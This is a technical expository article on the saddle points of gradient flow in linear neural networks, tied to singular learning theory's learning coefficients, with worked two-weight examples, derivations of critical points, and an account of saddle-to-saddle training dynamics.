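# Low-rank saddles of gradient flow and the singular geometry of neural networks

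## Saddles, rank and learning coefficients

A neural network computes a function that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the weights start out very small, the loss often stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops. During each flat stretch, the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but from which the loss can still fall in some direction. The network's function is very simple near the first saddle and gets more complicated from one saddle to the next. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe this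 pattern in several kinds of network and, for all of them, call a function simple if a network with few hidden units (the intermediate quantities between input and output) could compute it. In a linear network, which only multiplies its input by matrices, the number of hidden units needed is the rank of the product of those matrices, meaning the number of independent directions in its output.

The same low-rank points also stand out in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, and adjusts the probability of each setting by how well it predicted the data. The resulting distribution is the posterior. Most of the posterior can be concentrated at first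 on weights that fit the data only roughly but are very plentiful, and it moves to better-fitting, scarcer weights as the amount of data grows. The learning coefficient measures that scarcity, and in linear networks low-rank points often have a small one.

Both accounts therefore describe a progression from simple functions to complicated ones, one as training time passes and the other as the data set grows. This raises the question of whether their shared geometry also makes the two progressions follow the same order.

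### A network with two weights

The smallest linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so it computes $f(x)=abx$. (Larger linear networks do the same with matrices, $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x$, and the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is the end-to-end matrix.) Let the target be $sx$ with $s>0$, and scale the inputs so that $x^2$ averages 1. Half the average squared error is then

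$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-s)^2.$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that the weights move along a smooth curve. Here it reads

$$\dot a=(s-ab)\,b,\qquad \dot b=(s-ab)\,a.$$

The motion stops where $ab=s$ and the loss is zero, and also at the origin, $a=b=0$, where the loss is $s^2/2$. Near the origin the loss is approximately $s^2/2-s\,ab$. The loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle.

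Training stalls there because each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so both move slowly when both are tiny. If they start equal, the product $u=ab$ obeys the logistic equation $\dot u=2u(s-u)$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives this equation for each independent component of a larger two-layer linear network, following a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. With $s=1$ and both weights starting at 0.001, the product takes about 6.9 units of time to reach half its final value, but only 2.2 units to climb from 10% to 90% of it. If the weights start a thousand times smaller, the delay doubles to 13.8, while the climb still takes 2.2. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the same scaling at every saddle of a two-layer linear network, with a wait that grows like the logarithm of one over the initial size, followed by a move that takes a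 time of order one.

Practical training is noisier than gradient flow because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that in deep linear networks this noise mainly changes how long each transition takes. Gradient flow is therefore a reasonable idealisation to start from.

### The cross and the hyperbola

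The fibre of a function is the set of all weights that compute it. For the function $sx$ with $s\neq 0$, the fibre is the curve $ab=s$, a hyperbola with two smooth branches. For the zero function, the fibre is $ab=0$, a cross made of the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) uses this cross as its first example of a fibre with more than one component. Near any point other than the origin, the cross looks like a single line. At the origin the two lines meet and the curve has no single tangent, so the origin is a singular point.

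Training stalls at that same point but not elsewhere on the cross. At $a=1$, $b=0$, for example, the network still outputs zero and the loss is still $s^2/2$, but $\dot b=s$, so gradient flow moves away immediately. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) generalize this observation in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*. A point with zero gradient must be a saddle if, arbitrarily close to it, other weights compute the same function but have a nonzero gradient. If the point were a local minimum, any weights close enough to it with the same loss would also be local minima, so their gradients would be zero.

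Trager and colleagues call a critical point like the origin "spurious" because it comes from the way the weights produce the function. As a function of the slope $u$ alone, the loss is the parabola $(u-s)^2/2$, which has a nonzero derivative at $u=0$, so that point is not critical when the slope is adjusted directly.

In larger linear networks it helps to sort the weights by the rank of the end-to-end matrix. All the weights with a given rank make up a rank stratum. The two-weight network has only two: the cross is the stratum of rank 0, and everything off the cross has rank 1. A balanced point is one where every layer has the same rank as the end-to-end matrix. The origin is balanced, and the point $(1,0)$ is not, since one of its layers has rank 1 and the product has rank 0. (Papers on training often use "balanced" for a stricter condition that also matches the sizes of neighbouring layers.)

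### Measuring simplicity by volume

Singular learning theory compares fibres by the amount of room around them. Suppose the data come from a function that the network can compute, pick a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

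The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so good weights are more plentiful. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient by applying the same law to a small ball around one local minimum. When $m=1$, this coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the good weights each time the tolerance is halved. For an ordinary bowl such as $a^2+b^2$, the good weights fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$, which is half the number of weights, as in classical statistics.

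For the cross, let the target be zero and let both weights range from −1 to 1. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ means $|ab|\le\delta$, where $\delta=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, this region consists of a strip of width $\delta$ along one axis, with area $\delta$, and the part under the curve $b=\delta/a$ from $a=\delta$ to $a=1$, with area $\delta\log(1/\delta)$. The four quarters together have area

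$$4\delta\,\bigl(1+\log(1/\delta)\bigr).$$

Since $\delta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the cross has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Levine finds the same values for the loss $a^2b^2$, which differs only by a constant factor.

When the target is $sx$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, the good weights form a thin band around the hyperbola, with area close to $4\delta\log(1/s)$. Since $\log(1/s)$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. The ratio of the area around the cross to the area of this band grows very slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. With $s=1/2$, it is about 11 at $\delta=0.001$ and about 21 at $\delta=0.000001$.

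So in this example the learning coefficient is the same for the simple function and the complicated one, and only the multiplicity differs. The coefficients are equal because, by a general result of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, $\lambda$ for a linear network is half the codimension of the fibre, which is the dimension of the weight space minus the dimension of the fibre. The cross and the hyperbola are both curves in a plane, so each has codimension 1 and $\lambda = 1/2$. With more weights, the fibres of low-rank matrices can have higher dimension than those of high-rank ones, and then $\lambda$ differs.

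These volumes matter to a Bayesian because of the free energy. Given $n$ data points, the posterior density at weights $w$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data (strictly the negative log-likelihood, which for unit Gaussian noise is half the squared error plus a constant). The free energy $F_n$ of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of this expression integrated over the region, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. The exponential suppresses weights whose excess loss is much above $1/n$, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, with $w_0$ the best-fitting weights in the region. Taking minus the logarithm gives

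$$F_n\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n.$$

Watanabe proved a precise version, in which the remaining error stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The first term penalizes a bad fit and the others penalize complexity. At a million data points, the complexity terms total about 4.3 for the cross and 6.9 for the hyperbola. Raising the average loss by 0.00001 would add 10 to the first term, so the multiplicity matters little once the fits differ.

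This does not apply directly to training, because the pair $(1/2, 2)$ describes the cross when the true function is zero. If the target is $sx$, the origin is a saddle, and weights with lower loss fill a substantial part of any neighbourhood of it. The volume of weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the saddle's includes all of these, so it does not shrink to zero as $\varepsilon \to 0$. For this reason, Lau and colleagues define their local coefficient only at a local minimum, and Levine lists the right replacement at a saddle as an open problem.

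### Three things that go by the same names

The words "singular" and "critical" have several meanings in this literature, and the origin of the two-weight network fits more than one of them.

In optimisation, a critical point is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. The critical points depend on the data. For the target $sx$, they are the origin and the hyperbola $ab=s$, which changes with $s$.

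In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) use "critical" for weights where the Jacobian of the map from weights to functions has lower rank than usual. This property does not depend on data. The Jacobian is the matrix of the map's first derivatives, so where its rank drops, small changes in the weights can change the function in fewer independent directions to first order. In the example, the Jacobian is $(b,a)$, which has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient in function space multiplied by this Jacobian, so the loss gradient is zero at the origin for every target.

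Singular learning theory defines singular weights more broadly, as those where some small movement leaves the function unchanged to first order. Every point in the two-weight network qualifies, because increasing one weight can always be offset by decreasing the other. Kohn and colleagues describe the points where the rank drops further as the "most singular ones". They also cite a rule that the learning coefficient is half the rank of the Jacobian if the loss is exactly quadratic near the point. The rule correctly gives 1/2 on the hyperbola. It would give 0 at the origin, but the assumption fails there because $a^2b^2$ has no quadratic part, and the true value is 1/2. In this network, the drop in rank adds an extra logarithm but does not reduce $\lambda$.

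Algebraic geometers may instead mean a singular point of the set of functions, where that set has a corner or a crossing. The slopes of the functions $abx$ form a straight line, which is smooth at zero. But a linear network with a bottleneck, such as one with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, can compute exactly the 2×2 matrices of rank at most 1. These form a three-dimensional cone in four-dimensional space, with the zero matrix at its tip. Trager and colleagues recall that, in general, a set of matrices of bounded rank is singular exactly where the rank falls below the bound. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, call this notion and the one in singular learning theory "different and incomparable", since some convolutional networks have singular function sets even though the map from their weights is regular.

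For a generic nonzero target, the three properties come apart as follows.

| Weights | Zero gradient of the loss | Rank of the Jacobian drops | Singular point of the set of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight network, origin | yes | yes | no |
| Two-weight network, $(1,0)$ | no | no | no |
| Two-weight network, on $ab=s$ | yes | no | no |
| Bottleneck network, all weights zero | yes | yes | yes |
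| Bottleneck network, only the first layer zero | no | yes | yes |

The last row shows that geometry alone does not determine whether gradient flow stops. The map from weights to functions degenerates there, and the function is at the tip of the cone, but gradient flow continues.

### How the two accounts met

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that a linear network with one hidden layer has a single minimum, up to equivalent choices of weights. All its other critical points are saddles, at which the network keeps the wrong principal directions of the data or too few of them. Baldi added in a companion paper that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because they have fewer directions of escape. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that a critical point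 of a nonlinear network gives lines of critical points in a network with one more hidden unit, and argued that these lines can cause plateaus. They also noted that the weights with an unnecessary hidden unit are exactly the statistically singular ones. Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the full theory in a book in 2009. Work on linear networks continued separately. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved their training dynamics for special starting weights in 2013, and Jacot and colleagues named the saddle-to-saddle regime in 2021. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared training dynamics with Bayesian learning in a small nonlinear network, and found that the same family of critical points underlies both the plateaus of training and the regions where the posterior concentrates.

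Chen and colleagues saw "no necessary relation" between Bayesian transitions and the transitions seen in training. The posterior can shift between two regions that are far apart in weight space or separated by a high barrier, and gradient descent may then never move from one to the other. They hypothesized a weaker link, that Bayesian transitions between the same regions underlie the transitions seen in training.

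The two-weight network gives a reason for caution in relating training to the posterior. The time training spends near the origin depends on $s$ and on the size of the initial weights. The posterior depends on the prior and the sample size but not on the initial weights, so changing those weights can double the delay in training without changing the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) argues more generally that there is little a priori reason to expect practical optimisers to favour the most singular solutions as Bayesian inference does. But *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) considers it plausible that degeneracy helps guide training, through principles that are not yet understood.

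When there are two or more features, the order in which they are learned during training (the dynamical order) can be compared with the order in which they appear in the posterior as the sample grows (the Bayesian order). If training and the posterior pass through the same low-rank points, must the two orders be the same?

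## Why low-rank weights are critical points of a linear network

The two-weight network has a single saddle, the origin, but a linear network with several inputs and outputs has many. At each of them, the network computes part of the best linear fit to the data, with some features at full strength and the others missing. Setting the gradient to zero and solving shows why.

### Solving for the zeros

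Take a network with two layers and end-to-end matrix $W=W_2W_1$. Let $\Sigma_{xx}$, $\Sigma_{yx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ be the averages of $xx^\top$, $yx^\top$ and $yy^\top$ over the data, and write $\Sigma_{xy}$ for the transpose of $\Sigma_{yx}$. As a function of $W$ alone, half the average squared error has the gradient

$$G=W\Sigma_{xx}-\Sigma_{yx}.$$

The chain rule converts this into a gradient for each layer:

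$$\nabla_{W_1}=W_2^\top G,\qquad \nabla_{W_2}=G\,W_1^\top .$$

Suppose $\Sigma_{xx}$ is invertible. Then ordinary least squares has a unique solution, $W_*=\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$, and $G=(W-W_*)\Sigma_{xx}$. At a critical point both layer gradients are zero, and each of these two conditions constrains $W$.

Multiplying $W_2^\top G=0$ on the left by $W_1^\top$ gives $W^\top G=0$, and therefore $W^\top(W-W_*)=0$. The error $W-W_*$ is thus orthogonal to the column space of $W$, so $W=PW_*$, where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto that column space. The network therefore computes the least-squares solution, projected onto some subspace of the outputs.

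The other equation restricts the subspace. Multiplying $GW_1^\top=0$ on the right by $W_2^\top$ gives $GW^\top=0$, and substituting $W=PW_*$ turns this into

$$(I-P)\,\Sigma\,P=0,\qquad \Sigma=\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}.$$

Hence $\Sigma P=P\Sigma P$. The right-hand side is symmetric, so $\Sigma P$ is too, which means that $P$ and $\Sigma$ commute. A projection that commutes with $\Sigma$ projects onto a space spanned by eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

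The matrix $\Sigma$ has a simple meaning: it is the average of $\hat y\hat y^\top$, where $\hat y=W_*x$ is the least-squares prediction. Let its eigenvectors be $u_1,u_2,\dots$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\cdots>0$. Each eigenvector is an output direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the amount of squared output that a linear fit can explain along it. These directions, each with its matching input pattern $u_i^\top W_*$, are the features that the network can learn. At a critical point the network has learned a subset $S$ of them:

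$$W=\sum_{i\in S}u_iu_i^\top W_*,\qquad \text{loss}=\tfrac12\Bigl(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{yy}-\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

Conversely, every subset with no more features than there are hidden units occurs at some critical point. At one such point, each chosen feature has its own hidden unit, with outgoing weights $u_i$ and incoming weights $u_i^\top W_*$, and all other weights are zero. Baldi and Hornik found this structure for one hidden layer. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, prove the same formulas for any depth, where $S$ can have at most as many features as the narrowest layer has units.

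If there are $d$ features and no layer is narrower than $d$, there are $2^d$ subsets. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note that one of these corresponds to the global minimum and the other $2^d-1$ to saddles. With ten features, there are 1,023 kinds of saddle. If the narrowest layer has width $h$, only subsets of up to $h$ features count.

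As an example, suppose the inputs are whitened and the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1. We call the three features A, B and C, from strongest to weakest. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 9, 4 and 1, and a network with at least three hidden units has eight kinds of critical point.

| Features learned | Rank | Loss | Swaps that would lower the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7 | 0 |
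| C | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the number of ways to replace a learned feature with a stronger one that the network has not learned. Higher rank does not guarantee lower loss. For example, the rank-2 point with B and C has higher loss than the rank-1 point with A.

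Each function in the table generally has many critical weights. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $W_1$ with $DW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2D^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged and keeps the gradients at zero. The critical weights of a function of nonzero rank therefore form an unbounded set. Wendin and Altafini state that the set is also unbounded for the zero function, but the two-weight network is a counterexample because its only critical point with output zero is the origin.

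If two features have exactly the same strength, the finite list becomes a continuous family. The derivation above used only that $P$ commutes with $\Sigma$, so it still holds when an eigenvalue repeats. $P$ can then pick out any direction in the shared eigenspace, including mixtures of the two features. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) covers this general case, which Achour and colleagues exclude by assumption.

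### Why all but the best are saddles

From any critical point that is not a global minimum, at least one of two moves lowers the loss.

One is to swap a learned feature for a stronger missing one. Suppose that the network has learned only B. Replace its output direction by $u(\theta)=\cos\theta\,u_B+\sin\theta\,u_A$, and set the incoming weights to $u(\theta)^\top W_*$. The rank stays at 1 throughout, and the loss is

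$$5-2.5\sin^2\theta,$$

which falls steadily from 5 to 2.5 as the direction turns from B to A. The decrease starts at second order in $\theta$, so the loss curves downwards at the critical point. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that, among matrices of a fixed rank, every critical point except the best fit has a direction of negative curvature. Trager and colleagues count these directions, and their count is the last column of the table.

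When the learned features are already the strongest ones, no swap lowers the loss, but the network can add a feature if it has a spare hidden unit. Starting from the point with A alone, we can give the spare unit outgoing weights $t\,u_B$ and incoming weights equal to $t$ times the unit-length input pattern of B. The product then gains B with strength $t^2$, and the loss falls by $2t^2-t^4/2$, so it again curves downwards.

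Repeating these moves leads to a global minimum. From C, for example, a swap leads to A and two additions then complete the set, lowering the loss from 6.5 to 2.5, 0.5 and finally 0. Lejay and colleagues prove that such a descending path to a global minimum exists from every saddle at any depth, assuming only that the inputs are linearly independent. This rules out local minima that are not global, but it does not imply that gradient flow follows the path.

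The list of subsets is special to the squared loss. If the network has a bottleneck, a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output, the matrices it can compute do not form a convex set. Trager and colleagues consider the 3×3 matrices of rank 1. For almost every target, the squared distance to the target has three critical points on this set, one per feature, and a single local minimum. After almost any linear change of coordinates on the matrix entries, the loss is still quadratic but has 39 critical points over the complex numbers. The number of real ones depends on the target, and several can be local minima. In networks without a bottleneck, every local minimum of a smooth convex loss is global.

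### Where the gradient disappears

At the saddle with only A, the gradient in matrix space is far from zero. It is $G=\operatorname{diag}(0,-2,-1)$, which says that the loss would fall at once if the entries for B and C could grow. The weights nevertheless have zero gradient, because of how small changes in them affect the product:

$$dW=dW_2\,W_1+W_2\,dW_1 .$$

The rows of the first term lie in the row space of $W_1$, and the columns of the second lie in the column space of $W_2$. To first order, then, the weights can only produce changes that share an input direction or an output direction with what is already there. Trager and colleagues give the number of independent changes. For two layers with $d_x$ inputs and $d_y$ outputs it is

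$$d_y\operatorname{rk}W_1+d_x\operatorname{rk}W_2-\operatorname{rk}W_1\operatorname{rk}W_2 .$$

In the example, if both layers have rank $r$, $6r-r^2$ of the nine directions in matrix space are available: none at the origin, five at rank 1, eight at rank 2, and all nine at rank 3. The four missing at the saddle with A are the entries that connect the inputs of B and C to the outputs of B and C. Both nonzero entries of $G$ are among them, so changing the weights cannot reduce the remaining error to first order.

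Low rank therefore makes a saddle possible but does not guarantee one. Consider the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(1,0,0)$, with a single active hidden unit whose weights are both 1. It has rank 1, and the four directions are missing as before. But now $G=\operatorname{diag}(-2,-2,-1)$, and its first entry lies in a direction that the weights can reach, so gradient flow strengthens A without stalling until its strength is 3. Almost no point of a rank stratum is critical. The rank-1 matrices of this size form a set of dimension 5, and the network can be critical at only three of them. Each of these three is the best fit that uses one chosen feature, and one of them is the best rank-1 fit overall.

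Weights that produce the best rank-1 fit are not always a critical point. Take $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(1,0,0)$ and $W_1=\operatorname{diag}(3,\delta,0)$. Their product is $\operatorname{diag}(3,0,0)$, the best rank-1 fit, for every value of $\delta$. When $\delta\neq0$, the second hidden unit receives the input of B, but its output weight is zero. The loss gradient for that weight is $-2\delta$, so gradient flow immediately starts to move it away from zero. These weights are a critical point only when $\delta=0$.

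Balanced points have no such half-connected units, since no layer has a higher rank than the product. To first order, changing the weights at a balanced point can produce exactly those changes to the end-to-end matrix that keep its rank fixed. So a balanced point is critical if and only if its end-to-end matrix is a critical point of the loss restricted to matrices of that rank, that is, one of the partial fits listed above. An unbalanced critical point must also compute a partial fit, but unbalanced weights that compute a partial fit need not be critical.

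The saddle with A is spurious, like the origin of the two-weight network, because some small change to the function would lower the loss to first order, but no small change to the weights does. Trager and colleagues contrast such points with pure critical points, where the function is a critical point of the loss on the set of functions that the network can compute. All weights that compute that function are then critical. A network without a bottleneck can compute every matrix, and a convex loss on the set of all matrices has no critical points except global minima, so every saddle of such a network is spurious.

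With a bottleneck, whether a critical point is pure or spurious depends on the width. If the example network has only one hidden unit, the point with B alone is pure. No rank-1 matrix near it improves the loss to first order, and every factorization of it into two layers is critical. In a network with three hidden units, the same function has both critical and non-critical weights, and its critical points are spurious. As the width grows, the low-rank partial fits stop being critical points in the set of functions and remain critical only for some weights, because of the way the weights multiply.

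### Redundant hidden units stay redundant

The saddles are also connected by sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. Write $w_i$ for the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$ and $v_i$ for its outgoing weights. In these terms the gradient flow of a two-layer network, as Zhang and colleagues write it out, is

$$\dot v_i=-G\,w_i,\qquad \dot w_i=-G^\top v_i .$$

The matrix $G$ changes during training, but at each moment it is the same for all units. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, their derivatives are also zero, so the weights stay zero. More generally, suppose that $\sum_i c_iv_i=0$ and $\sum_i c_iw_i=0$ for the same coefficients $c_i$, not all zero. By the same equations, the derivatives of these sums are zero, so the units remain linearly dependent throughout training.

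Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, obtain the same result for any depth and any differentiable cost from two symmetries. The first is inclusion, which turns a narrow network into a wider one by adding hidden units with zero weights. The gradient of the wide network is then the gradient of the narrow one, padded with zeros. The second is rotation of a hidden layer by an orthogonal matrix $O$, with $W_1\to OW_1$ and $W_2\to W_2O^\top$. This leaves the function unchanged and rotates the gradient in the same way, so a rotated path of gradient flow is still a path of gradient flow. Dependent units reduce to the case of inclusion, since a suitable rotation turns the combination that cancels into a single unit with zero weights.

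Each independent relation of this kind reduces the network's usable width by one. If all three hidden units in the example network start with proportional incoming and outgoing weights, the network trains exactly like one with a single hidden unit. It can settle at A with a loss of 2.5, and it will never learn B. This point is a minimum for the one-unit network but a saddle for the full network, which has enough hidden units to learn B too.

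The protected quantity is the number of independent units. The rank of the product can still change, as it does when the two-weight network leaves the point $(1,0)$, where its single unit is disconnected but not zero. For the rank itself to persist, the layers must also match in size. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, use the fact that the difference

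$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$$

stays constant during gradient flow, as does its counterpart for each pair of neighbouring layers in a deeper network. In the two-weight network this difference is $b^2-a^2$. If it is zero at the start, a unit or combination of units with no incoming weights has no outgoing weights either, so there are no half-connected units. Bah and colleagues show that the end-to-end matrix then moves within the set of matrices of its initial rank, and can lose rank only in the limit of infinite time.

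Small random weights satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Their hidden units are almost surely independent, and the conserved difference is tiny but not zero. Training therefore starts close to the low-rank invariant sets but not on them, so it can eventually leave a saddle.

### Depth and non-strict saddles

With more layers the critical functions are the same, but some of the saddles are flatter. In a network with $L$ layers the gradient for layer $i$ is

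$$\nabla_{W_i}=(W_L\cdots W_{i+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{i-1}\cdots W_1)^\top ,$$

so the layers on both sides can suppress it. Three weights are enough to show the effect. For the loss $\tfrac12(abc-s)^2$, a point with output zero is critical whenever at least two of the three weights are zero. At $a=b=0$, $c=1$, the loss nearby is about $s^2/2-s\,ab$, which curves downwards just as in the two-weight network. At the origin it is about $s^2/2-s\,abc$. All second derivatives vanish there, and the loss falls only at third order.

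A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue, and non-strict if it has none. At a non-strict saddle, second derivatives are not enough to find a direction of descent or to tell the saddle from a minimum. Wendin and Altafini give the example of $x^4/4$, whose second derivative is also zero at its global minimum, $x=0$.

Achour and colleagues determine exactly which saddles of a deep linear network are non-strict. If the network has learned the wrong features for its rank, such as B without A, the saddle is strict at every depth, because replacing B with A lowers the loss at second order. Non-strict saddles can occur only at a best fit of some rank $r$ below the maximum, where the only way to lower the loss is to add a feature.

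Whether second derivatives detect that descent direction depends on the ranks of the layers. A second-order change alters two layers at a time. It can add a new feature only if the layers between the pair and the layers outside it can both carry one more direction than the $r$ already in use. If, for every choice of two layers, one of these groups has rank only $r$, the saddle is non-strict. Three layers of rank $r$ guarantee this, because altering any two layers leaves at least one of the three unchanged. A two-layer network has no other layers to block the change, so all its saddles are strict. With three or more layers, every best fit of less than maximal rank has both strict and non-strict critical weights, as the three-weight example shows for rank 0.

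So in a network with three or more layers, every balanced saddle at a best fit is non-strict. In the three-feature example, these saddles are the balanced points with no features, with A, and with A and B. If a spare chain of hidden units has zero weights in all $L$ layers, raising each of those weights to $t$ adds a feature of strength $t^L$, and the loss falls by about $s\,t^L$, where $s$ is the full strength of the feature. With $s=1$ and $t=0.1$, the loss falls by about 0.01 for two layers and 0.00001 for five.

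Bah and colleagues show that gradient flow converges to a strict saddle only from a set of starting weights with zero volume. A two-layer linear network therefore reaches a global minimum from almost every start, which Chitour and colleagues had proved under stronger assumptions on the data. They also conjectured the same for any depth, but their argument works only if every saddle has a negative eigenvalue. For deeper networks, Bah and colleagues prove only that almost every start leads to the best fit of some rank, which might be lower than the network allows.

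Non-strict saddles can also delay training for longer. Achour and colleagues started a five-layer linear network near saddles of both kinds, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm, and trained it with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Training usually left the strict saddles quickly and spent many more passes through the data near the non-strict ones. They expected non-strict saddles to be much rarer, and noted that nobody had studied which kind training approaches. Jacot and colleagues partly answered this question for very small initial weights by proving that the first saddle after the origin has rank 1 in every layer. If that saddle is the best rank-1 fit and the network has at least three layers, it is non-strict.

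## How gradient flow moves from one saddle to the next

A linear network with ten features, trained from very small random weights, usually passes close to only ten of its 1,023 kinds of saddle: the origin, then the best fits of ranks 1 to 9 in order. Near each saddle, the tiny weights for features the network has not yet learned grow exponentially, and those for the strongest such feature grow fastest. When the weights for that feature are large enough to lower the loss, the weights for the other unlearned features are still small, so the network ends up close to the next saddle.

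### One cycle

Take a network with two layers and whitened inputs. The least-squares solution is then $M=\Sigma_{yx}$, and the gradient in matrix space is $G=W-M$. Write $M$ as a sum of features,

$$M=\sum_i s_i\,u_i r_i^\top ,$$

where $r_i$ is the unit-length input pattern of feature $i$, $u_i$ is its output direction, and the singular value $s_i$ is its strength. (The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the previous formulas is $s_i^2$.) For the target $\operatorname{diag}(3,2,1)$, the features A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1.

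Two vectors describe what the hidden layer does with feature $i$. The vector $a_i=W_1r_i$ contains each hidden unit's response to the feature's input pattern, and $b_i=W_2^\top u_i$ contains each unit's weight to the feature's output direction. Their dot product $a_i\cdot b_i$ is the strength with which the network currently computes the feature.

Near the origin, $W$ is a product of two tiny matrices, so $G\approx -M$ and gradient flow is almost linear:

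$$\dot a_i=s_i\,b_i,\qquad \dot b_i=s_i\,a_i .$$

The sum $a_i+b_i$ grows like $e^{s_it}$, and the difference $a_i-b_i$ shrinks like $e^{-s_it}$. The two vectors therefore become nearly equal, so the hidden units that respond to a feature's input also drive its output. The weights of stronger features also grow faster. In each unit of time, the weights of A grow by a factor of $e$ relative to those of B. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, compare this stage to power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

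The loss shows almost none of this, because weights of size $\varepsilon$ give a product of size $\varepsilon^2$. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves, for one kind of random initialization, that the network's singular directions line up with the target's while the loss is still at its initial value. In the limit of small initial weights, the squared distance between the network's top $k$ directions and the target's falls at least as fast as $e^{-2(s_k-s_{k+1})t}$. The time needed for alignment therefore does not depend on $\varepsilon$, whereas the time before the loss first drops is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

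The linear approximation fails once the weights of A reach order one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, write the full equations as

$$\dot a_i=s_i\,b_i-\sum_j (b_j\cdot a_i)\,b_j,\qquad \dot b_i=s_i\,a_i-\sum_j (a_j\cdot b_i)\,a_j .$$

The term with $j=i$ slows a feature's growth as it approaches full strength, and the other terms make different features compete for the same hidden units. At this stage only A is large, so the network behaves as if it had a single hidden unit. A grows to strength 3, the loss falls quickly from 7 to 2.5, and the network comes close to the saddle where A is the only learned feature.

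There $G$ is close to $\operatorname{diag}(0,-2,-1)$. The entry for A is now near zero, and the entries for B and C are unchanged from the origin. Let $h$ be the unit vector along which $a_A$ and $b_A$ now point. By the equations above, the part of $a_B+b_B$ along $h$ shrinks at rate $s_A-s_B=1$, while the part perpendicular to $h$ keeps growing at rate $s_B=2$. So B can now grow only in hidden directions that A does not use. Zhang and colleagues describe the weights at every later plateau as again following a linear equation, with the learned features projected out of the target, so that the strongest remaining feature outgrows the others.

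At the saddle with B alone, the first rate has the opposite sign, so A would grow along B's hidden direction at rate 1. This swap makes the saddle unstable even for a network with one hidden unit. Training from small random weights does not normally get near this saddle, because A has already grown more than B when the weights leave the origin.

### The time each feature takes

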